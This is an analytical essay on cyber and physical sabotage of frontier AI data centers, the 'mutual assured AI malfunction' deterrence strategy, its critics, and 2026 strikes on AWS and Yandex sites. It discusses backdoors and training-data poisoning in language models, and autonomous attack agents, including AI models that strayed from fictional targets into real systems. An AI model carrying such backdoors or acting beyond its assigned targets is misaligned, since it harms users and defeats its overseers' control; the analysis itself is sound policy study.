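A frontier AI data center, one that trains or runs the most advanced models, may contain tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips working as a cluster. Cluster software divides the work among the chips and keeps it going when some of them fail. Storage systems hold the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a failure.

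The chips need constant power and cooling. Most sites draw electricity from the local grid and keep batteries and generators for outages. Much of this equipment is networked, and researchers have found vulnerabilities in a popular backup power supply and a popular cooling controller, according to SANS's *SEC536*. Outside suppliers maintain some of the equipment remotely. Digitalisation World's *Why AI data centres are becoming a critical infrastructure cyber risk* notes that even subtle interference with power or water can disrupt a site without destroying anything.

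New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides AI data center security into six layers, including data, software and physical access. An owner that finds an intruder in one layer has to check the others.

Some data centers also rent computing power to outside customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes two Russian sites that both train AI and host everyday cloud services. An attacker who wanted only to stop the training at such a site could also shut down a bank.

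### Four kinds of disruption

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, discusses cyber attacks that would slow a training run, corrupt a model, damage equipment or cut power. There is little public experience of such attacks, so the recovery times below are rough estimates.

| Kind of attack | Recovery time | Who else it would harm | What the owner would see |
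|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing a training run | Days after the owner finds the cause, which could take months | Almost nobody, if the cluster only trains models | More failures or slower progress than expected |
| Corrupting a model | Days to months, depending on the age of the last checkpoint the owner trusts | Anyone who uses the model | Worse test results, or nothing |
| Damaging equipment | Weeks to months, depending on spare parts | Any cloud customers at the site | Breakdowns that could be ordinary wear |
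| Cutting power | Hours to days, if nothing else breaks | Cloud customers and perhaps neighbors on the same grid | An immediate outage that could be a grid fault |

An owner might never notice the first kind of attack. If an attacker cut a cluster's useful output by 10 percent, a training run that should have taken 100 days would take

100 ÷ 0.9, or about 111 days.

Companies often miss their schedules by more than that. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, which gives an attacker cover. But an attack that relies on this cover fails the first of the four tests by design, as Stuxnet did.

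An attack on equipment could be mistaken for ordinary wear. The power demand of AI chips rises and falls so sharply that batteries, generators and cooling units already malfunction or wear out early, according to the OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026).

The attacker therefore faces a trade-off. Slowing a training run would harm the fewest outsiders, but the owner would find it the hardest to recognize. A power cut would be obvious and would give the owner less reason to suspect tampering with its models, because the attacker might never have entered the cluster. However, it could leave the neighbors without power.

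### A hypothetical two-week shutdown

Suppose a state wants only to delay a rival's AI project by two weeks. It breaks into a company's training cluster, keeps it from running for 14 days and then lets it restart. It steals nothing, alters no models and has no access to other sites. This is about as limited as an attack on a cluster's software could be.

The owner would first ask whether the cluster had broken down on its own. Large clusters fail often, so engineers might spend a day or two looking for a bug. But it is unusual for a cluster to stop completely and fail after every restart. The attack would pass the first test, because the engineers would probably suspect one before long.

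The target could recognize the attack as limited only with the attacker's help. It might not otherwise know who was responsible, since several governments might want to delay the project and the intruder could also be a stray AI agent, like the one that broke into Hugging Face. Suppose the attacker privately tells the owner's government that it was responsible, that the shutdown will last two weeks and that it has done nothing else. The government now knows who did it, but has to decide whether to believe the other two claims.

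The attack would have trouble passing the third test, because the owner would want to know whether the intruder had stolen the weights. Copying them leaves the originals in place, and the shutdown could have been a distraction. Records of outgoing traffic might show whether the weights were taken, if the owner kept those records where the intruder could not change them. If the weights were stolen, the harm would not end after two weeks, because the rival would have a permanent copy of the model.

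The owner's government would also ask whether the attacker was after military customers. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* (2026). If the cluster in the hypothetical also ran models for the military, an operation aimed only at the training run could deprive the armed forces of a system they relied on. The attacker might not have known that the military used the cluster, but during a crisis the armed forces might take the loss as preparation for an attack.

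Finally, the owner would ask whether the intruder was also in its other data centers. As earlier victims discovered, a search that finds nothing doesn't rule this out. If the same administrators and software ran several sites, the company might disconnect all of them while it searched, extending the shutdown well beyond the one cluster the attacker had chosen.

The attacker's limit has another weakness on the fourth test, because nobody can see a two-week limit until the two weeks are over. The government may have to choose its response by the third day, when a two-week shutdown looks the same as a permanent one. If the company's engineers restored the cluster on the ninth day, the attacker could never show that it had meant to stop. Two weeks also differs from three only in degree, so it is not the kind of limit that Schelling thought rivals could easily recognize.

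### Why doubt about a model can outlast the outage

Long after the cluster restarted, its owner might still not know whether the intruder had altered a model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it behave in ways that help the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A coding model with a backdoor might write secure software for most customers but insert flaws when it detected a government project.

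The owner could check fairly quickly whether the intruder had changed its finished models. It could compute a digital fingerprint from each model's weights and compare it with one recorded before the intrusion. If any of the weights had changed, the two fingerprints would not match. This works only if the intruder couldn't also change the recorded fingerprints.

A model that was still in training is much harder to confirm as intact. Its weights change constantly, so the owner has no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. Crude damage would still cause a sudden jump in the model's errors, but subtle tampering might not. Repeating the training might not settle the question either, because two runs on the same data usually produce somewhat different weights. The owner could save enough detail to audit every step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to require an impractical amount of storage.

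Testing the finished model may not reveal a backdoor, because the backdoor can stay dormant until its trigger appears. Examining the model's weights often works better, but an attacker could design a backdoor to evade that too.

The intruder might also have changed the training data. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. Suppose the owner has a filter that catches 99.9 percent of malicious documents. For 250 to get through, the intruder would have to add

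250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents.

For a very large model, Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would be about 0.0003 percent of the training data. The experiment used models with up to 13 billion weights, far fewer than the model in this calculation, so the true number for a frontier model could be different. But an owner probably could not check all its data well enough to rule out such a small change.

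Banerjee and Aarne conclude that a developer may never be completely sure of a model's integrity. They suggest using suspect models under constant monitoring and with restricted freedom to act. This may be a sensible way to keep a model in service, but the owner still has to maintain the monitoring and restrictions after the attack ends.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more skeptical, saying that nobody has established how feasible such tampering is in practice and that some researchers expect security measures to prevent it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher placed malicious text in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards. But the researcher didn't need to break into DeepSeek, and bypassing safeguards falls far short of making a model act for a foreign power.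 The case shows that tampering is possible, but it doesn't show that an intruder could secretly tamper with a well-defended company's model in two weeks.

Even a small chance of tampering could make the owner cautious enough to turn a short attack into a long one. Suppose that the training run had reached day 80 when the cluster stopped, and that investigators think the intruder may have got in on day 20. If the owner goes back to its day-20 checkpoint, the total delay is

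14 + 60 = 74 days.

The attacker meant to cause a two-week delay but, without taking any further action, has caused a delay of more than ten weeks. The owner's government could reasonably judge the attack by the longer delay.

Doubt can also spread to whatever people made with the model. In a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, a coding model with a backdoor writes flaws into American software, and Chinese intelligence agencies use them to break into financial, military and industrial systems. The model's developer discovers the backdoor nine months later. Government and businesses then have to replace years of software because they can't tell which parts are safe. An owner that only suspected a backdoor would face some of the same choices about software it had already shipped.

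### What the strikes of 2026 damaged

A drone strike on a data center raises fewer questions about the models than a cyber attack does, since an explosion can destroy weights but can't secretly rewrite them. However, a drone strike doesn't necessarily do less harm to bystanders. Two sets of strikes in 2026 visibly damaged buildings and also cut off services that ordinary people used.

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit its site and caused a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Within two days, AWS said that drones had "directly struck" the two Emirati sites, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon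 Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

It is less clear whether Iran meant to damage the site in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone, in which case it may have been spillover.

*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The US military did not disclose whether it had lost anything, but businesses, financial institutions and government bodies lost services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists two large banks,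 two payment apps and a ride-hailing service among those affected.

The disruption was so wide partly because cloud companies design their backups for accidents. They divide each region into availability zones, separate data centers that back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, so recovery plans designed for a failure in a single place failed. Six months later, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of those zones. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline.

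In October, Ukrainian drones struck three of the six Russian data centers owned by Yandex, a technology company that provides email, taxis, payments and cloud computing. President Volodymyr Zelensky acknowledged the strikes and called them a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. "We always respond in kind," he said (Antoniuk 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Yandex had about 64,000 cloud customers at the time but did not say how many the strikes affected.

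Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes how losing the data centers affected people who depended on them. Some could not access money in their Yandex payment accounts, and one said they had no money left for food. Services that monitor blood sugar for people with diabetes had problems, as did a St. Petersburg airport. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis.

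Yandex restored the key functions of all its services within about three weeks, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* reports that repairing the buildings will take months, and RFE/RL's Russian service reported that replacement equipment could take up to half a year to arrive. According to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), Yandex says that 2.84 percent of cloud customers' data cannot be recovered because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform.

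The three sites also housed Yandex's AI supercomputers. A week after the first strikes, the Council on Foreign Relations expected Russian AI to suffer, since the machines use American chips that Russia can't easily replace. But on October 26 Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them somewhere safer, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports. Yandex has a reason to play down its losses. If the company's account is true, the strikes stopped taxis and payments but spared the AI hardware, the opposite of what an attacker trying to delay an AI project would want. For 18 days after the first strike, outsiders could see the burned buildings but did not know whether the supercomputers inside had survived.

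An attack's effects can therefore be clear without being limited. Russia knew who had struck Yandex, why, and which buildings were on fire, but the strikes also disrupted life in several other countries. A cyber attack on an isolated training cluster, by contrast, might harm only one company but leave it unsure for months about what had happened.

Although the effects were clear, Russia also could not tell from them when Ukraine would stop. Within days, Ukraine hit another data center, which Russia's largest bank was building. The phrase "in kind" indicated what sort of target Ukraine would choose, but not how many it would hit.

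### Attacks by autonomous agents

The attacker in the hypothetical controlled every step, but it might instead use an AI agent that could plan and carry out an operation for weeks without supervision. Such an agent could change its approach when defenders blocked it, copy itself to more machines and find new ways in. These abilities would help it reach a well-defended cluster, but they would also make the attack harder to limit, because the agent would decide where to go as it worked. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, wrote conditions into its code that determined which machines it would damage.

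Some invented numbers show how small errors could add up. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions during an operation, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of taking it outside the network it is supposed to attack. The chance that it stays inside throughout is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

The accidents of 2026, in which AI models meant to attack fictional targets broke into real ones, suggest that this worry is realistic. Even a simple program can spread further than its author expected, as the Morris worm did in 1988 when it infected roughly a tenth of the computers on the internet.

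An agent could also be more selective than ordinary malware. Before shutting down a server, it could read the owner's documents and leave the server running if a hospital used it. The attacker could require a person to approve every move to a new network and program the agent to shut itself down if it lost contact. These safeguards would make an attack slower and easier to defeat, so an attacker in a hurry might skip them. If the safeguards failed, copies of the agent might still be spreading when the two weeks were over.

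The target would have trouble seeing any of these limits. Engineers could read the conditions in Stuxnet's code, but an agent's behavior depends on its model, its instructions and what it encounters. Investigators might recover the instructions and still not know how the agent would interpret them. Anthropic had to revise its explanation of its models' accidents even though it had their transcripts.

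### Would a separate training site be easier to attack discriminately?

The harm in the Gulf and Russia spread because so many people shared the damaged sites. If a remote data center only trained models, had its own power plant and served no outside customers, an attacker could stop it for two weeks and harm almost nobody but the owner. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centers away from cities for a similar reason, and want rivals to accept inspections that would distinguish dangerous AI projects from everyday services.

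Such a site would also offer a limit that rivals could recognize, because disrupting training is different in kind from disrupting public services. The owner's government could soon check that banks and hospitals were still working, without analyzing any code.

Few owners may want to keep their training sites separate from other services. Computing capacity is scarce, as one cloud executive told Haranas, so a company has good reason to rent out its chips or run its own products on them between training runs. A site that was a safe target in June could be serving a hospital by September, so an attacker would need recent intelligence. A large site on the public grid could also affect its neighbors if it suddenly stopped drawing power.

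Separation does much less to settle the owner's doubts about theft and tampering. A site used only for training would probably hold the company's most valuable unfinished models, which are also the hardest to check. The attacker could avoid raising some of these doubts by disrupting the site's own power plant without entering the cluster, and then privately admitting it. The owner would see a sudden outage with a known cause, no harm to the public and little sign that anyone had accessed the weights. The owner would still have to check whether the attacker had moved from the power plant's network into the cluster.

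## Does cyber sabotage work as the first step in deterring a rival's AI project?

If an attacker halted work at one training site for two weeks and privately admitted doing so, it might persuade the owner's government that it wanted nothing more. Using a cyber attack for mutual assured AI malfunction is harder, because the attacker has to convince the rival both that worse will follow if its AI project continues and that nothing more will follow if the project stops.

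Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They think that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and if every government expects this, none should try to gain sole control.

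The strategy's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. A state following this strategy instead threatens to act first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone.

The proposal arranges the possible acts on an escalation ladder:

| Step | Example | What the rival would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's research | Usually nothing |
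| Covert sabotage | Hackers or insiders quietly degrade a training run | A disappointing model |
| Open cyber attack | Disabling a data center's cooling or power supply | A sudden outage |
| Physical strike | Bombing a data center | An explosion |
| Wider hostilities | Threats to targets unrelated to AI | A military crisis |

Hendrycks and colleagues want both governments to know this escalation ladder, and to know that the other knows it, so that neither mistakes a small attack on an AI project for the start of a general war.

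David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons to start with mild attacks. The rival gets a chance to back down, and the attacker finds out whether mild methods are enough. The second reason makes the first harder to act on, because if the attacker moves from hacking to missiles, the rival can't tell whether the attacker is raising the pressure or has found that the hacking failed.

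### A warning that nobody notices

Hendrycks and colleagues value covert sabotage because it can pass for an ordinary bug, so an attacker could slow a project with little risk of retaliation. But sabotage that passes for a bug can't serve as a warning, because it gives the people running the project no reason to think that anyone objects.

Knowing about the ladder doesn't solve this problem and could add another, because a company that expects covert sabotage has to consider it as a possible cause of every unexplained failure. Suppose the company has 20 such failures in a year and one is sabotage. If its investigators recognize real sabotage half the time and wrongly suspect it in one ordinary failure in ten, they will on average identify 0.5 real attacks and mistake 1.9 ordinary failures for attacks. Nearly four in five of the warnings the company thinks it has received would be ordinary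 failures.

On a more charitable reading, covert sabotage is meant to buy time and open attacks are meant to warn. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), claims only that early attacks can "act as a message" when all other communication has failed. On this reading, the open cyber attack is the lowest step that can convey a warning. But by then the attacker may have been sabotaging the project secretly for months, and the target government, investigating the open attack, could discover that the campaign had started well before the warning.

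The proposal also leaves unclear whether the attack depends on what the rival does. One version of its summary says that states "may threaten to sabotage" dangerous projects for deterrence, while another, in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, says they "may preventively sabotage" them. A rival has a way to avoid a threatened attack but may not have a way to avoid a preventive one, because the attacker wants to stop the project whether or not the rival is willing to negotiate.

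### "Stop here" or "the campaign has begun"

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers a similar argument for early attacks in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, in response to the complaint that the strategy has no clear red lines. If China started near the bottom of the escalation ladder, Washington could learn from the first attacks what China would not tolerate, and the two governments could still bargain before anyone used missiles. The paper collects the best arguments on each side, and Delaney does not endorse all of them.

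Suppose Chinese hackers shut off the cooling at an American training cluster for three days, and American officials are sure China did it. They could read the attack in two ways. China may object to one training run and be willing to leave the company alone if the run ends. Or it may have decided that the United States must never build superintelligence, and be starting with the easiest method. The attack would look the same in both cases, with a single target, a short outage and no deaths.

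Even if the ladder were common knowledge, officials could not tell from it which reading was right. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to show a willingness to escalate, so officials who concluded that a campaign had begun would be partly right, but they would still need to know what would end it.

If China wants to stop only one run, Washington can pause it and negotiate. If China wants to stop every American project, Washington has reason to move its models, protect its data centers, speed up the work and perhaps strike back. Officials who can't tell which China wants will probably at least improve their defenses, since that makes sense in either case.

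China could misread that in turn. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival hardens its AI project and rejects demands for transparency and talks, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a government that only feared further attacks would also harden its data centers. Refusing to talk is better evidence of hostility, though Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that American leaders might refuse because negotiating under threat would look like giving in to blackmail.

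A warning to stop is also useful only if the target knows where to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human researchers. Abecassis objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The line also comes very late, when a rival may have little time left to respond.

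Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. They cite the US power grid, which no cyber attack has taken down even though Washington has never specified which attacks would bring a nuclear response. But rivals may have held back for other reasons, such as saving their access for a war. The comparison is also imperfect, because a company already training a model would not know from a vague warning what it has to change, whereas a state can obey a vague warning against attacking the grid by leaving it alone.

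### Delay without denial

Abecassis's main objection is that sabotage would probably slow an AI project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and return to an earlier checkpoint. An attack on hardware would have to reach many kinds of equipment run by different organizations, and operators could switch off the power before the attack finished spreading.

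His historical example is Stuxnet, which he says probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. The figure most likely comes from the estimate by Albright and colleagues that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its 8,692 centrifuges, or 11.5 percent. If so, it is weaker evidence than it looks. Stuxnet may not have caused all of those losses, and its makers may have kept the damage low on purpose, which an attacker that wanted to halt an AI project would have no reason to do.

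Abecassis also draws some evidence from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides continued at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

These games also suggest that sabotage could lose whatever value it had as a signal. If each side disrupts the other every month, neither would read one more disruption as a warning about anything in particular. A government would have to start its signaling with something noticeably worse to get its rival's attention.

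Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the strategy can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push a rival toward safer ones, and the rival would have to spend money on defenses instead of research. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow or redirect a project, but that is a more modest aim than deterring it. A rival that diverts money to defenses has also not necessarily understood what the attacker wants.

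### Why a rival might continue anyway

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would deter a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state that halts its project loses "essentially the same" thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. A state that would lose its project either way may as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

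A simple model shows what the attacker would have to add. Let *V* be the value of finishing the project, *p* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *c* any further cost the state suffers if the sabotage succeeds. Stopping voluntarily is worth zero. The state then does better by stopping only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *V*.

If the project is worth 100 to the state and sabotage works nine times in ten, the further loss has to exceed about 11 to deter the state from continuing. If sabotage works half the time, the loss has to exceed 100. With no further loss, the state should continue unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

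Some of that loss could come from the investment the state wastes by continuing. The rest would have to come from punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis uses deterrence theory to make the same point, arguing that threatening to make a project fail is usually more stable than threatening punishment, but that an attacker has to rely on punishment if sabotage can't reliably do that.

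This conflicts with showing limited intent. A small, reversible cyber attack is the easiest kind to accept as limited, but it adds very little to *c*. Threatening much worse would raise *c* but make the limit harder to believe. A cautious government may still stop its AI project because it fears losing a huge investment or starting a war. But Abecassis adds that a government that expects a rival to dominate it may accept risks it would normally avoid.

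Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a state would seek dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected a series of increasingly severe attacks. They also object to RAND's description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defense. The target may see the sabotage as the aggression, especially if its government thinks it is only letting companies build useful products. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now treat AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable, and this would have to change for the strategy to work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change as officials grasp the danger. Until then, a sabotaged government is likely to think it has been attacked without provocation.

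### An attack without a sender

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a state knows who attacked it. An attacker using advanced AI could imitate another country's code and methods, and the victim might never find out who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their strategy doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason not to start its project, whoever the saboteur is.

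The answer is sound for deterring an attack in advance, but it doesn't help once an attack has happened, because the target can't settle a dispute with an unknown opponent. If Washington doesn't know whether China or Russia disabled a cluster, it doesn't know whose objections to consider, and a concession to one would not stop the other. It also can't compare the attack with the more violent options the attacker had, and Lonergan's argument for restraint depends on that comparison.

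### Attacking the wrong project

Before sending any message, the attacker has to decide that the rival has gone too far. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to expect mistakes:

- Chips, computing power and data centers are easier to count than better algorithms, which may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025.
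- A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories at many sites may share the work.
- The spying needed to watch a rival also lets a state steal its secrets, so the rival may treat the watching as hostile.

A state could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a rush toward superintelligence.

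Some invented figures show how common the second mistake could be. Suppose that 5 percent of the large projects a state watches really are bids for dominance. Its intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 90 percent of those, and for 10 percent of the others. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 32 percent.

If the state attacked after every alarm, about two in three attacks would hit projects that had not crossed the line. The owners of those projects would be especially unlikely to understand the attack as a message to stop. A government that knows it is not seeking dominance would look for another explanation for the attack, and during a crisis the obvious one would be preparation for war.

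Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence is dangerous, but they say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their strategy. They add that inspections and regular talks, which they also recommend, would reduce the danger. They are right that a frightened state might attack even without a doctrine that accepts sabotage as a response, but such a doctrine would probably make officials quicker to act on a doubtful warning.

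### Delaney's estimate

Delaney puts the chance that something like this strategy will slow AI development at about 25 percent. The calculation takes the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, and multiplies three estimates:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China's attacks set American AI back by six months or more (60 percent).
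3. If both of those happen, the United States gives way instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

Delaney treats the three as largely independent. The multiplication doesn't require this, since each estimate already assumes that the earlier ones hold. The same figures also imply a chance of

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.168, or about 17 percent,

that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. So if the attacks happen, the odds of success are only three to two, and some of the failures could be wars.

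These estimates are one analyst's judgments, and there are no similar past events to check them against. They may also leave out the strategy's best outcome, in which the United States expects to be attacked and never starts racing. The second estimate covers every kind of attack from hacking to nuclear strikes, so the chance that cyber attacks alone would be enough must be lower, but Delaney does not give a separate figure.

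### Alternatives from RAND

The RAND critics of sabotage have since proposed alternatives to it. RAND's *Stability* describes its research program, whose stated aim is to prevent a great-power conflict over advanced AI.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centers by dispersing, hiding and defending them. Mazarr argues that mutual assured AI malfunction reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could win by striking first, so states should make a first strike on AI projects useless rather than constantly threaten one.

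A mutual promise not to sabotage would make any later sabotage easier to interpret, because it sets the kind of all-or-none limit that Schelling thought rivals could recognize. If a little sabotage were allowed as a warning, they could disagree about how much was too much. But a promise is easy to make and break, and neither government could confirm that the other had removed its implants. If both sides hid their data centers, each would also conceal what the other most wanted to see. Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance threatens a rival with defeat. He accepts that leaders who came to expect a sudden breakthrough might still attack.

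Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their strategy, the United States would prepare to cope however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. A country that can lose a cluster for a month without falling behind also has time to investigate before responding. That time would help it recognize a limited attack, but its resilience would make the attack nearly useless as pressure.

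Delaney notes that people who prefer deterrence by sabotage to an American race might, by contrast, want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. If hackers can still get in, a rival has less need for missiles. But the same weaknesses would also let in thieves and third parties, so the project's owner would have more suspects to consider after every attack.

Game theory does not settle which approach is more realistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other even though both would gain from cooperating. In the simplest version of the model, the two states sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding decisive new weapons or the possibility of a first strike. Cooperation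 becomes possible once the model includes dangers to both players, such as AI that escapes control. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes instead that restraint is already the rational choice for each country.

Whether states sabotage each other's AI projects depends on the payoffs. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and mutual sabotage 2, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 1. Each state then gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does. But if sabotage also carries a risk of war that lowers the saboteur's payoff by 2, each state loses 1 by sabotaging, and restraint becomes the better choice. Leaders are therefore more likely to sabotage a rival's project if they think a cyber attack is a safe first step.

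### What would make sabotage easier to read?

An attacker could do four things to help its rival understand a cyber attack as a limited warning. Each would cost it something.

The attacker could state a demand, such as a pause in one training run. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article by the strategy's supporters, calls for the United States to make its position on rivals' destabilizing projects clear. A demand gives the rival a way to end the attacks, which silent sabotage does not. But it also reveals what the attacker's spies know about the project, and if the demand comes before the attack, the rival can move or protect its equipment. The attacker then has to act if the rival refuses and stop if the rival complies, even if the attacker would like to ask for more.

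The demand must also concern something both sides can observe. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier than automated research, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Satellites and trade records could reveal much of this activity. But an attacker that enforced such a line would have to accept it too, and would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

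**Private avowal.** The attacker could privately admit responsibility to the rival's leaders and tell them that it plans nothing further. Washington and Beijing may soon have a suitable channel. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a line for reporting incidents, according to the American account described in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). She classes these steps as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding, rather than arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement.

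A government that used the line to admit sabotage would lose its deniability and might provoke the retaliation it hoped to avoid. The rival might also stop trusting the line, which both countries would need if an AI system caused an accident. The admission would be hard to believe unless the attacker also gave up its remaining implants, which it needs for the next step on the escalation ladder.

**Agreed thresholds.** If two governments had agreed that certain AI projects were unacceptable, the target of an attack could recognize it as enforcement of a known rule. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to work toward such an understanding through continuing talks. The attacker would have to obey the same rule and accept that its own projects could be sabotaged if they crossed the threshold. It would also find it harder to justify attacking a project below the threshold, however worrying that project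 looked.

*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* goes further and proposes an international organization to control computing resources. The organization and every member state could each monitor and halt dangerous AI development anywhere. An attack under such a system might be easier to understand, but a country would have to let many others acquire the means to shut down its data centers. If someone used those means without permission, the target would also have more possible attackers to rule out.

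Inspectors could establish whether a project had crossed the threshold before anyone attacked it, and whether it had stopped afterward. This would address Arnold's concern about false alarms and let the rival prove that it had complied. Hendrycks and Khoja mention methods such as checking chip locations and using AI to help inspect data centers. But China would be very unlikely to admit American inspectors unless it could send its own to the United States, so an attacker would have to open its most valuable sites to people who might steal from them.

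Abecassis sees a circular problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat. It could instead threaten something easier to find than a secret AI project, such as ordinary industry, but he thinks other states would resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fear of sabotage gives rivals a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. That may be true if the threat comes before any attack, but a company that had just found saboteurs in its cluster would be less willing to let in experts from the government responsible.
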